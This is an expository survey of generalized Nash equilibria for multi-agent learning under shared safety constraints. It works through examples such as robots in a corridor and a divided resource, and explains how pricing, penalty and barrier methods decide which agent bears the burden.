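# Shared safety limits among many learning agents and who should bear them

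## Limits that several agents must respect together

A shared constraint limits the joint behaviour of several agents, so what one may do depends on what the others do. *Who Bears the Burden?* by Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) gives the example of two delivery robots that reach a narrow corridor at the same time and must not collide. One is carrying an urgent package, and the other is on its way to collect a package. Either can prevent a collision by yielding, but a delay is worse for the loaded robot. The rule against collisions does not determine which robot should wait, and it would still be satisfied if both did.

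Many shared limits don't specify who must give something up to meet them. A cap on a district's electricity use limits the total, but any building in the district could make the saving. If one owner ran all the agents, this would hardly matter, because the owner would decide which agent gives way, for example by sending a loaded robot through first. It matters when the agents have their own goals and nobody can give them orders. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a driver, a firm, a robot or a program. An agent's burden is what it gives up, compared with its preferred action, to keep within the shared limit.

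### From Nash equilibrium to generalized Nash equilibrium

Game theory is the usual mathematics for such situations. A game consists of a set of agents, the actions open to each, and a cost for each agent that depends on what all of them do. Economists more often use pay-offs, which are costs with the sign reversed. An agent's best response is the action that minimizes its own cost while the other agents' actions stay fixed. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defined an equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which each agent's strategy is a best response to all the rest, so no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium may still be a bad result for individual agents or for the whole group.

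In Nash's games each agent has a fixed set of options. A shared constraint breaks that assumption, since whether the loaded robot may go depends on whether the other one goes. A generalized game therefore gives each agent a set of permitted actions that varies with the actions of the others. Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, write xᵢ for the choice of agent i, x₋ᵢ for the choices of all the others, Jᵢ for agent i's cost and Cᵢ(x₋ᵢ) for the set of choices that the others leave open to agent i. A joint choice x is a generalized Nash equilibrium (GNE) if, for every agent i, xᵢ lies in Cᵢ(x₋ᵢ) and

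Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every yᵢ in Cᵢ(x₋ᵢ).

In words, the joint choice respects the constraint, and no agent can lower its own cost by a permitted change of its own action.

The word "permitted" is important in this definition. Suppose that the loaded robot loses 3 by waiting, the empty robot loses 1 by waiting, and neither loses anything by going. If the empty robot goes and the loaded one waits, the loaded one would do better by going too, but the constraint forbids this because they would collide. This outcome is a GNE even though the loaded robot loses 3. The reverse outcome, in which the empty robot loses 1, is also a GNE. If both wait, either could safely go and do better, so this outcome is safe but is not an equilibrium. The definition therefore rules out both robots waiting but does not determine which one yields.

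The model comes from the mathematical economics of the 1950s. Debreu (1952), in *A social equilibrium existence theorem*, described agents whose available choices depend on the actions of all the others, and gave general conditions under which an equilibrium exists. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, needed the idea because consumers can buy only what fits their budgets, at prices that depend on other people's choices. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, added a model of how players adjust their strategies before they reach an equilibrium.

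In *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) call a constraint shared when all players face the same condition. Safety limits tend to be of this kind. A collision between two robots involves both of them, and an overloaded power line affects everyone who draws from it. A consumer's budget, by contrast, limits only that consumer, even though other people's choices affect it.

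### Two agents and one unit of a resource

The corridor offers only all-or-nothing burdens. A slightly richer example lets the agents divide the burden in any proportion. Agents 1 and 2 each want one unit of a resource, say charging power for an electric vehicle, and there is only one unit for both. They take amounts x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and the shared constraint is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Agent i pays the cost

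(aᵢ/2)(1 − xᵢ)², with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1.

An agent's burden is how far it falls short of the whole unit, bᵢ = 1 − xᵢ. Its loss is zero when it gets the whole unit and grows with the square of the burden, so a little restraint causes little loss, and each further bit adds more than the last. For the same burden, agent 1's loss is three times agent 2's. Since b₁ + b₂ = 2 − (x₁ + x₂), the constraint requires the two burdens to add up to at least 1.

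If agent 2's amount is fixed at x₂, agent 1's cost keeps falling until x₁ reaches 1, so agent 1 takes as much as the constraint permits, which is 1 − x₂. By the same reasoning, agent 2's best response to x₁ is 1 − x₁. Both conditions are the same equation, x₁ + x₂ = 1, so every split of the unit in which both amounts lie between 0 and 1 is a GNE. There are no other equilibria, because either agent would take any of the resource that remained, and the constraint rules out a total above 1. The equilibria form a line segment from (1, 0), where agent 1 has everything, to (0, 1), where agent 2 does.

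At each of these equilibria the constraint is binding, meaning that the total is exactly at the limit and relaxing the limit would help at least one agent. The numbers 3 and 1 don't affect the set of equilibria, because each agent considers only its own cost. The set would be the same if agent 1 minded a shortfall three hundred times as much as agent 2. At the endpoint (1, 0), agent 1 gives up nothing, and agent 2's restraint alone keeps the total within the limit. This is close to the pattern in economic models of free-riding, where an agent takes less care because the care of others already keeps the group safe.

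The example would have infinitely many equilibria even if the agents did not both want everything. The survey *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) gives a version in which one player wants 1 and the other only 1/2, with the same limit on the total. The second player never takes more than 1/2, which removes half of the segment, but every point at which the first player gets between 1/2 and 1 is still an equilibrium. Hall and colleagues study two charging vehicles that also face a price that rises with total demand. With a capacity of 1, the equilibria in their symmetric case run from (0.182, 0.818) to (0.818, 0.182), because a vehicle with nearly all of the charge would rather take a little less than pay for the last of it. They describe a continuum of equilibria as typical, even where each agent on its own has a single best choice.

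### The multiplier as a shadow price

The equilibria differ in how hard the limit presses on each agent, and calculus gives a measure of that pressure. Take a split in which both agents get something. The method of Lagrange turns agent i's constrained problem into an unconstrained one by putting a price λᵢ on the constraint, so that the agent minimizes

(aᵢ/2)(1 − xᵢ)² + λᵢ(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

At the minimum the derivative with respect to xᵢ is zero, which gives −aᵢ(1 − xᵢ) + λᵢ = 0, and hence

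λᵢ = aᵢ(1 − xᵢ) = aᵢbᵢ.

Agent i's multiplier, λᵢ, is the rate at which the agent's cost would fall if the constraint were relaxed slightly and this agent got all the extra room. A further condition requires that λᵢ is never negative, and that it is zero whenever the constraint has slack.

At the even split, the multipliers are 1.5 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2. Giving agent 1 an extra hundredth of a unit lowers its cost from 0.375 to about 0.360. Giving it to agent 2 instead lowers that agent's cost from 0.125 to about 0.120. The savings are about 0.015 and 0.005, or a hundredth of each agent's multiplier.

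Economists call the multiplier a shadow price. It is the most that the agent would pay, per unit, for a little more of the resource. At the even split, agent 1 would pay up to 1.5 per unit, and agent 2 would give up a small amount for anything above 0.5, so both would gain from a small trade at any price in between. But the game contains no payments, so agent 2 has no reason to take less, and agent 1 cannot take more until agent 2 does. A GNE requires only that no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone, so a division can be an equilibrium even when both agents would gladly trade away from it.

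The agents share one constraint, but each has its own multiplier for it. As the split moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1), agent 1's multiplier rises from 0 to 3 while agent 2's falls from 1 to 0. The two multipliers are equal only when agent 1 gets three quarters of the unit. A generalized Nash equilibrium (GNE) with equal multipliers is called a variational equilibrium, and one whose multipliers are in ratios fixed in advance is called a normalized equilibrium.

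### What changes when the agents learn

The definition of an equilibrium does not explain how agents reach it. Learning agents act, observe the resulting cost, and shift towards actions that have had lower costs. Often they know little about each other's goals. In the example, agent 1 has to find out how much agent 2 leaves over, but it never needs to know a₂, because one agent's best response does not depend on another agent's cost function. Jordan and Kamgarpour analyse learners of this type, who all update at once from the local slopes of their own utility and of the shared constraints, without coordination or communication. Whether such learners converge at all has to be proved mathematically.

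Where they come to rest depends on the path. Let both agents start with nothing:

- If agent 1 moves first and plays its best response, it takes the whole unit. If agent 2 moves first, agent 2 does.
- If both raise their amounts at the same speed and stop when the unit runs out, they end at the even split.
- If each raises its amount at a speed equal to the slope of its own cost, aᵢ(1 − xᵢ), agent 1 moves faster because it has more to gain. They hit the limit at about 0.68 and 0.32.

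All of these end points are generalized Nash equilibria, so neither agent has a reason to move from any of them. Hall and colleagues note that, likewise, the equilibrium most algorithms reach depends on where they start. Someone who sees that a group of learners has settled within the limit therefore still knows little about whether the burden is divided sensibly.

Learning creates a second difficulty. Cao and colleagues point out that each agent's update changes which actions are open to the others, so every agent learns in surroundings that the rest keep changing. The limits in their paper apply to the expected cost over a whole run of the task. A single run can therefore exceed a limit while the average stays within it, which would be tolerable for an electricity budget but much less so for a corridor.

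### Hard limits and penalties

Under the definition of a generalized Nash equilibrium, outcomes that break the constraint are not available. This is an odd assumption for agents who choose at the same moment, since both robots could decide to go. The economist Ichiishi raised this problem in 1983, in a passage that Facchinei and Kanzow quote. A player must know the others' strategies to know its own options, and the others must know that player's strategy to know theirs. Ichiishi concluded that the construction was a "pseudo-game", useful only for proving existence theorems.

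Facchinei and Kanzow find this too narrow. They reply that the model can describe and explain, and that designers can use it to set rules and taxes. One can also imagine mechanisms that lead self-interested players to satisfy the constraint. They add an example with no real players. Telephone wires in one bundle disturb each other's signals, and an engineer has to decide how much power each wire gets. The engineer treats the wires as players, calculates the equilibrium and sets the power levels to match.

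The reply is convincing where someone can identify the mechanism that enforces the limit. A charging station that never delivers more than its capacity makes the limit hard. The corridor has no such mechanism unless an engineer installs one, and without it a collision remains possible, though it carries a very high penalty. Breaches also spread. Jordan and Kamgarpour observe that when some players violate a safety constraint, the others may have no permitted response left. If three agents share one unit and two have taken 0.6 each, the total exceeds the limit even if the third takes nothing.

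The alternative to a hard limit is a penalty that an agent may choose to incur. Suppose that in the two-agent example each agent loses p for every unit by which the total exceeds 1. Agent i gains aᵢbᵢ per unit from taking a little more, so it exceeds the limit whenever its multiplier is larger than p. A split remains an equilibrium only if neither multiplier exceeds p. With p at 3 or above, every split remains an equilibrium and the penalty works just like a hard limit. With p = 1, agent 1 must get at least two thirds. At p = 0.75, the only remaining split gives three quarters to agent 1 and one quarter to agent 2. Below 0.75, the agents exceed the limit. With p = 0.6, for example, they take 0.8 and 0.4, exceeding it by 0.2, because each would lose more by cutting back than it would save in penalties. The size of the penalty thus determines whether the limit holds and, over a wide range,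 who bears the burden, so a designer who considers only whether the limit holds will also influence how the burden is divided without intending to.

Learning systems mostly use penalties because a penalty, unlike a prohibition, gives the learner a gradient to follow. Cao and colleagues use a standard scheme that raises the penalty rate while the measured cost is above the budget and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under budget. The budget is meant as a firm limit, but the scheme does not prevent breaches while the penalty rate is still settling.

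### Which outcome arises, which is efficient and which is fair

A shared limit raises three questions that are easy to confuse: which outcome the agents will reach, which outcome is efficient, and which is fair. A few of the equilibria in the two-agent example show how much the answers can differ. Each pair gives agent 1's figure first.

| Amounts | Burdens | Multipliers | Costs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
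| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.094 and 0.281 | 0.375 |
| 0.634 and 0.366 | 0.366 and 0.634 | 1.098 and 0.634 | 0.201 and 0.201 | 0.402 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.375 and 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 1.5 and 0 | 1.5 |

Any row of the table can occur. Which one to predict depends on who moves first, how fast each agent adjusts and what enforces the limit.

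An outcome is efficient in the weak sense, due to Pareto, if no agent can gain without another losing. Every split in the table meets this condition, because more for one agent always means less for the other, so it can't help us choose between them. An outcome is efficient in the strong sense if it has the lowest total cost. Minimizing (3/2)b₁² + (1/2)b₂² with b₁ + b₂ = 1 gives b₁ = 1/4 and b₂ = 3/4, which is the second row of the table and has a quarter of the last row's total cost. The even split has the same total cost as b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1.

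Fairness can be defined in even more ways. Equal amounts would favor the fourth row, equal costs the third, and equal shadow prices the second. The best choice among them depends on what a₁ = 3 represents. Hall and colleagues scale up one vehicle's cost by the same factor to model a more critical need for charge, and they ask whether that number is a sound measurement or only what the agent reported. If it is a report, an agent can get a larger share by exaggerating. The underlying issue is comparability, or how far it makes sense to measure one agent's costs against another's. Where it makes no sense, the last column of the table adds quantities that have no common unit, so neither the strong sense of efficiency nor equal costs as a standard of fairness can be applied.

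## What has been proved about reaching an equilibrium

Learning agents can settle at a generalized Nash equilibrium only if the game has one. Even then, they may be unable to find it or may break the shared limit many times on the way. Mathematicians have proved results on all three points, but under different assumptions, and common safety limits violate some of those assumptions.

### What the existence theorems assume

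Debreu's theorem applies even when each agent has its own constraint. It requires each agent's utility to be quasiconcave in its own action, which roughly means that utility has a single peak when only that action varies. It also requires each agent to have at least one permitted action, whatever the others do. Jordan and Kamgarpour regard this last assumption as too restrictive for safety limits. But without further assumptions, a game with individual constraints may have no equilibrium.

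Rosen's theorem applies when all agents face the same constraint. It requires that the permitted joint choices form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two permitted joint choices is also permitted, and that each agent's utility is concave in its own action. The two-agent example meets these conditions because the average of any two divisions within the cap is also within the cap, and each agent's loss grows faster as its share shrinks. The theorem does not require that an agent always has a permitted action left.

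Convexity matters because the proofs rely on fixed-point theorems. A best-response map takes each joint choice to the agents' best responses to it, and an equilibrium is a point that this map leaves in place. The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani guarantee such a point for suitable maps from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself. Without convexity, such a point may not exist. For example, a quarter turn of a flat ring moves every point, because the centre, which would stay in place on a solid disc, is not part of the ring.

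These theorems prove only that at least one equilibrium exists. They don't show where it is or rule out a line of equilibria like the one in the two-agent example.

### Why collision avoidance does not fit

Suppose two robots move along a line and must stay at least one metre apart. Positions 0 and 2 are safe, and so are positions 2 and 0. Halfway between these two joint positions, both robots are at 1 and collide. The safe joint positions therefore don't form a convex set, and Rosen's theorem doesn't apply. Convexity fails even if one robot stands still. If robot 2 stays at 1, robot 1 is safe at 0 and at 2 but not in between.

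One remedy is to fix the order of the vehicles in advance. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (2025) gives an example with three racing cars, two of them in the same lane. To prevent collisions, it requires that car 2 finish the step no further forward than car 3. This constraint, x₂ ≤ x₃, is linear and therefore convex. Starting positions set the order on a racetrack, but the robots in the corridor have to settle it themselves, so a rule of this form would decide who yields before the game began.

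Other researchers keep the nonconvex constraint and look for a solution numerically. *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) simulates three robots steering through hallways with two choke-points, each minimizing its own speed and turning. In the run shown in detail, the robots stayed far enough apart even between the time steps of the calculation, though sometimes only narrowly. A successful run shows that a solution can be found for one arrangement of starts and goals, but Rosen's theorem still gives no guarantee for other arrangements.

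### Constraints that are concave for each agent separately

Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium exists under a weaker condition on the constraint, which they write as c(x) ≥ α. They require c to be concave in each agent's own action when the other actions are fixed. Each agent's permitted actions then form a convex set, although the permitted joint actions may form a curved region or several separate pieces. Utilities must be concave in the same sense. Wherever constraints bind, each agent must also be able to relax all of them at once by moving its own action in some direction.

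The corridor meets these conditions if the robots choose at random and the limit applies to the risk of a collision. Suppose the robots go with independent probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the limit is p₁p₂ ≤ 0.01. The pairs (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) are both permitted, but their midpoint, (0.505, 0.505), has a collision risk of about 0.26, so the permitted region isn't convex. The theorem still applies because, with p₂ fixed, the risk is proportional to p₁, and a linear function counts as concave. However, the theorem doesn't determine who should yield, since every pair with p₁p₂ = 0.01 is an equilibrium. These equilibria range from the loaded robot always going and the empty one going one time in a hundred to the reverse.

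Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem covers limits on products and on averages over independent random choices, which many learning systems use to express safety. Their paper mentions collision avoidance as a motivation, but the theorem doesn't cover a minimum distance of the kind described above, because the safe positions of a single robot lie in two separate pieces.

Their proof uses contractibility in place of convexity. A region is contractible if it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving itself. Each agent's permitted set is convex, so the region can shrink along one agent's actions at a time. The agents give their best responses in turn, because simultaneous responses could land outside the region. The boundary condition keeps these responses from changing abruptly. One of their examples violates this condition. Its constraint, (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) ≥ 0, permits two squares that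 touch at a corner. As x₁ passes ½, the permitted range of x₂ switches from one half of the interval to the other, so agent 2's best response can change abruptly.

In another example, the same product must lie between 1/111 and 1/11. The permitted region then consists of two separate curved pieces, and if agent 1 plays ½, agent 2 has no permitted action. Neither Debreu's nor Rosen's theorem applies, but the new one does. Its proof works on each piece separately, so each piece contains at least one equilibrium. Agents that learn by small permitted steps cannot cross the gap, so their starting point determines which piece they end up in.

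### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

Even when an equilibrium is proved to exist, finding it can be extremely slow. Researchers usually measure this difficulty using a class of problems called PPAD. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, describes these as problems whose solutions must exist because of a particular combinatorial principle. The principle is, roughly, that a path with a known starting point must end somewhere, although reaching the end may take exponentially many steps. The hardest problems in this class are called PPAD-complete. Computing an ordinary Nash equilibrium is one of them, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every such problem.

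An ordinary game is a generalized game whose shared constraint never binds, so finding a generalized Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as finding an ordinary one. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (2023) finds efficient algorithms only for special settings with very stringent assumptions. Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that when constraints are concave only in each agent's choice separately, finding even one permitted joint choice can be NP-hard. Many of the methods below therefore assume that the agents already know a safe starting point. Robots often have one because they can begin by standing still at a distance from one another, but cars on a motorway don't.

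In games without constraints, a mediator makes an equilibrium easier to compute. The mediator gives players coordinated recommendations, as a traffic light does for drivers, and no player gains by ignoring them. This is called a correlated equilibrium, and efficient methods for computing one exist. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) proves that a mediator doesn't help in general when agents share a limit. With such coupled constraints, even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete to compute. Under a standard hypothesis about PPAD, the time needed grows faster than any polynomial, even with a fixed number of players.

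These results concern the worst case, so a particular problem, such as two robots sharing a corridor, may still be easy to solve. But they rule out a fast general-purpose method unless the whole class of problems turns out to be easy, so researchers look for structure that makes particular families of games tractable. Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, relies on each agent's state evolving independently of the others, and reviews work on two other structures, two-player zero-sum games and potential games. Work on shared limits has used potential games in particular.

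### Why potential games are easier

In a potential game, a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its own action. If agent i changes its action and its cost falls by 0.2, the potential also falls by 0.2, whichever agent i is. Many models of road traffic, communication networks and competing producers have this property. The two-agent example has it too, because each agent's cost depends only on its own amount. Its potential is the total cost,

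Φ(x₁, x₂) = (3/2)(1 − x₁)² + (1/2)(1 − x₂)².

Agents that improve one at a time always lower Φ, so they can't cycle. When they all follow their own gradients at the same time, they jointly follow the gradient of Φ, so searching for an equilibrium becomes ordinary gradient descent. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) adds that extremely high precision probably remains hard to reach.

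A permitted choice with the lowest potential, Φ, is always an equilibrium. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) proves that this also holds in games with shared constraints. In the two-agent example, this choice is the division into 0.75 and 0.25. But the even split is also an equilibrium, even though Φ is higher there, because neither agent can lower Φ alone without exceeding the cap. A potential makes it easier to reach some equilibrium, but a shared constraint can stop the agents well above the lowest potential.

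### A common price for the constraint

The most widely used method charges all agents the same price m for the shared resource and adjusts this price until demand fits the limit. Each agent minimizes its own cost plus m times its amount, which in the two-agent example gives

xᵢ = 1 − m/aᵢ, with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1.

After each round, the price changes by 0.5 times the excess of the total over the cap, but never drops below zero. If the price starts at zero, the first rounds are as follows.

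| Round | Price m | x₁ | x₂ | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.722 | 0.759 | 0.278 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.259 | 0.012 |

The excess equals 1 − 4m/3, and each round cuts it to a third of its previous size. The price approaches 0.75, and the amounts approach 0.75 and 0.25. These amounts are the variational equilibrium, and the method converges to them because it gives both agents the same price.

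The agents exceed the cap in every round, although by less and less. The price has to rise by 0.75 in total, and each unit of excess raises it by only 0.5, so the excesses add up to 1.5 units. With a step of 0.1 instead of 0.5, they would add up to 7.5 units, so a smaller step produces more violation overall. If the price starts high, at m = 1 and again with a step of 0.5, the agents begin below the cap and approach it from below, but somebody must know beforehand which price is high enough.

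Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games*, treat the price as the action of an additional, fictitious player that gains from a higher price whenever the agents exceed the limit. A coordinator who measures the excess can play this role, or each agent can keep its own copy of the price if every agent can measure the excess. The real agents need very little information. They try random actions near their current choice, observe the resulting payoffs, and adjust the choice accordingly. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour prove convergence for games with a strictly convex potential, but the agents are guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only once they have converged.

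### How fast the agents converge

In later work the same two researchers replace the potential with a condition called strong monotonicity. Let M(x) be the list of slopes of the agents' costs, each with respect to that agent's own action. The game is strongly monotone if some number ν > 0 satisfies

(M(x) − M(y)) · (x − y) ≥ ν‖x − y‖² for all joint choices x and y.

In the two-agent example, the left side is 3(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)², so the condition holds with ν = 1. Roughly, each agent's own cost must curve strongly enough that the agents' reactions to one another die out.

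Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games*, study strongly monotone games with linear shared constraints. They give what they believe are the first convergence rates for agents that observe only costs and constraint values. Their error bound after t rounds shrinks almost as fast as 1/t^(1/4) if each agent observes one cost value per round, and almost as fast as 1/t^(1/2) if it observes two. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many rounds with one observation and about 100 times as many with two. The proof adds a small pull of the price towards zero, which fades over time. Without this pull, the combined game of agents and price isn't strongly monotone.

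Agents that can compute slopes converge faster. Jordan, Lin and Zampetakis (2023), in *First-Order Algorithms for Nonlinear Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, analyse methods that turn the constraint into a penalty and solve a series of ordinary games. In strongly monotone games, these methods need on the order of 1/√ε slope calculations to reach an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Jordan and colleagues also warn that strong monotonicity guarantees a single equilibrium in an ordinary game but not in one with a shared constraint, where the equilibria may not even form one connected set. The two-agent example is strongly monotone but has a segment of equilibria, only one of which is variational.

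Most of the convergence theory therefore concerns the variational equilibrium. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) seeks this equilibrium under nonlinear shared constraints, explaining that generalized Nash equilibria as a whole are hard to characterize and compute. Computational convenience does not show whether equal multipliers are a good way to divide a burden.

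### Why a common price can fail in Markov games

In the games so far, each agent makes a single choice, perhaps many times over. In a Markov game, the agents act repeatedly as the state of their surroundings changes, and their joint actions determine both the rewards and the next state. An agent's policy gives the probability of each of its actions in each state. A constrained Markov potential game is a Markov game that has a potential and a limit on the expected total of some unwanted quantity, such as the number of near-collisions in a run.

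With only one agent, penalizing the cost works in such a model because strong duality holds. For any penalty rate λ, one can calculate the highest attainable value of the reward minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. The lowest such value over all penalty rates is never below the best reward that the limit permits. Strong duality means that the two are equal, so the right penalty rate causes no loss in performance.

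Alatur and colleagues show with a very small game that this property can fail when there are two agents. Each agent chooses action 1 or action 2, and both receive the same reward: 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 if they differ. The cost is 1 if both choose action 2 and zero otherwise, and its expected value may not exceed ½. If the agents choose action 2 with probabilities p and q, independently, the expected reward is

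3 − p − q + 3pq, subject to pq ≤ ½.

The best permitted choice is p = q = √½ ≈ 0.71, with a reward of about 3.09. If a price λ replaces the limit, the expression to maximize becomes 3 + λ/2 − p − q + (3 − λ)pq, and its maximum is always at a corner. Both agents choosing action 1 gives 3 + λ/2, and both choosing action 2 gives 4 − λ/2. Below λ = 1, the best policy is for both to choose action 2, which makes the cost twice the limit. Above λ = 1, the best policy is for both to choose action 1, which earns a reward of 3. At λ = 1, the price that solves the pricing problem, the two policies tie at 3.5, and one of them is unsafe. No price leads to the policy that earns 3.09.

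The gap between 3.09 and 3.5 arises because the agents choose their actions independently, with no common signal. If they could both act on the same coin toss, choosing action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails, they would earn 3.5 on average and meet the limit exactly. A single agent controlling both actions can coordinate them this way, which is why strong duality holds in the single-agent case.

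Agents that respond only to each other can do worse than the joint calculation suggests. Suppose both start with action 2 at a price of zero, and the price rises each round by half of the excess. Neither agent gains by switching alone until the price passes 2, so they spend at least eight rounds at twice the permitted cost. Then both switch to action 1 and stay there, even after the price has fallen back to zero, because neither gains by switching back alone.

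The counterexample shows that the method can fail, but not how often. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments with prices in cooperative games gave good results, though without guarantees.

### Learning policies without a price

Alatur and colleagues propose that the agents take turns. Starting from a joint policy that respects the limit, each agent works out its best permitted policy while the others stay fixed, which is a one-agent problem that existing methods can solve. Only the agent with the largest gain then changes its policy. Each change raises the potential by a minimum amount, so the process must eventually reach a point where no agent can gain much, and it stops there. In their counterexample, agents that start at p = q = ½ stop after one change, with one agent always choosing action 2 and the other choosing it half the time. The result is a safe equilibrium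 with a reward of 3, slightly less than the best possible.

Turn-taking requires coordination, which competing firms or passing vehicles may not have. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, let all agents update at the same time. Each agent observes only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and the common cost. If it estimates that the cost is within the limit, it takes a step that improves its own reward. Otherwise, it takes a step that reduces the cost. An added term penalizes distance from the previous policy, so the joint policy changes slowly and each stage of the problem becomes convex.

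The guarantee requires the agents to start from a policy strictly within the limit, and at every stage some nearby policy must satisfy the constraint by some margin. The cost function must be the same for all agents, and the state and action sets must be small enough to list in a table. All agents must also run the same algorithm, which the authors admit may count as implicit coordination. Under these assumptions, at least one of the policies reached during learning is an approximate equilibrium in expectation. With sampled data, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving the permitted error takes about 128 times as much data. In simulations, between two and eight factories under a pollution tax reached an equilibrium that approximately met a minimum production requirement. Policies tried during learning may still break the limit.

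Both approaches limit the expected cost over a whole run. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, instead require safety in every state that the agents visit. A state can be safe now and still lead inevitably to an accident, as when two vehicles are ten metres apart but moving too fast to stop in time. The agents therefore first learn a set of states from which they can stay safe forever. Inside that set, they choose only actions that keep them there and improve their reward one agent at a time. Outside it, they try to keep violations small.

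Li and Azizan prove that this process converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium when there are finitely many states and actions, the outcome of each action is certain, and all agents have the same reward. Sharing a reward removes any conflict over who should give way. Even then, the safe set is optimal only in the sense that no agent can improve it alone, although two agents together might.

### Staying within the limit while learning

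Some methods guarantee that no step breaks the constraint. Jordan and Kamgarpour do this for potential games with a logarithmic barrier. From the objective it minimizes, each agent subtracts a small multiple η of the logarithm of the room left under the limit. The resulting penalty grows without bound as the room shrinks to zero, and the agents take smaller steps as they approach the boundary. From a strictly safe start, with exact gradients, they reach an ε-approximate equilibrium within on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, compared with 1/ε² for similar games without a shared constraint. In a simulation of five players sending traffic over a network with two capacity-limited links, the total flow stayed within both capacities throughout.

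The barrier also affects how the agents divide the burden. In the two-agent example, both agents face the same marginal charge, which is η divided by the remaining room. With η = 0.01, they settle at about 0.747 and 0.240, leaving 0.013 of the resource unused. As η shrinks, these values approach 0.75 and 0.25. The method leads to the same equilibrium as a common price without setting a price explicitly.

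Sachs, Hadiji and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Feasible Point Method for Benign Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, allow the agents limited communication. Before each round, every agent announces a region within which it will act. The regions are small enough that any combination of actions from them is safe, and only one agent at a time may move its region. This guarantees safety in every round. To prove convergence, however, they assume a "benign" game, whose single equilibrium lies strictly inside the limit. In such a game, no agent has to give anything up once learning is over. The two-agent example is not benign, since all of its equilibria lie exactly at the cap. They also report experiments in which the method converged safely in games that are not benign.

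*Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026) proves convergence even when the limit is binding. Its rule lets the total rise no faster than α times the remaining room, so the total slows as it nears the cap and never passes it. The agents also exchange their multipliers with neighbours until all of them agree, and they end at the variational equilibrium. The proof requires a safe start, linear constraints, strong monotonicity and a large enough α, which in the two-agent example means above 9/4. A smaller, more cautious α can restrict the agents' movements too much for the proof of convergence to hold. The theorem covers continuous motion, whereas a computer acts in steps, and the requirement of linear constraints excludes the minimum distance between robots.

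### Separate multipliers and the starting point

Agents may not want to reveal their multipliers, which contain information about their costs. In *Distributed GNEP Algorithms without Multiplier Sharing and Applications to Multi-Robot Coordination*, Yin (2026) lets each agent keep its own multiplier without sharing it. Yin proves that the agents converge to an equilibrium in strongly monotone games with linear shared constraints, but which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start.

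A simplified version of the two-agent example shows why. Each agent has its own multiplier mᵢ and chooses xᵢ = 1 − mᵢ/aᵢ. Both multipliers change by 0.5 times the excess. Because the multipliers always change by the same amount, the initial difference between them never disappears.

- If both multipliers start at 0, the run is identical to the one with a common price and ends at 0.75 and 0.25.
- If agent 1 starts at 1 and agent 2 at 0, they end at 1.5 and 0.5, which gives the even split.
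- If agent 1 starts at 0 and agent 2 at 1, agent 1 takes the whole unit immediately and nothing changes after that.

An agent can thus obtain a larger share by starting with a lower multiplier. The convergence proof doesn't address this incentive because it assumes that everyone follows the algorithm. In Yin's simulations, robots whose variables all started at zero reached a variational equilibrium, which is consistent with the first case.

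### What the proofs leave out

The guarantees apply to games with well-behaved cost functions or to policies that fit in a table. Most current learning systems use deep neural networks, which have a very large number of adjustable weights. An agent's reward is generally not a concave function of those weights, and the data give only noisy estimates of its slopes. Li and Azizan's deep-learning version only approximates the procedure for which they prove convergence. In their tests it reduced violations compared with earlier methods, a weaker result than the theorem's guarantee that every state is safe. Jordan, Barakat and He leave an extension beyond tables to future work.

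Most of the proofs also do not cover agents that depart from the prescribed algorithm. For example, a vehicle from another manufacturer or a human driver may adjust at a different speed or not at all.

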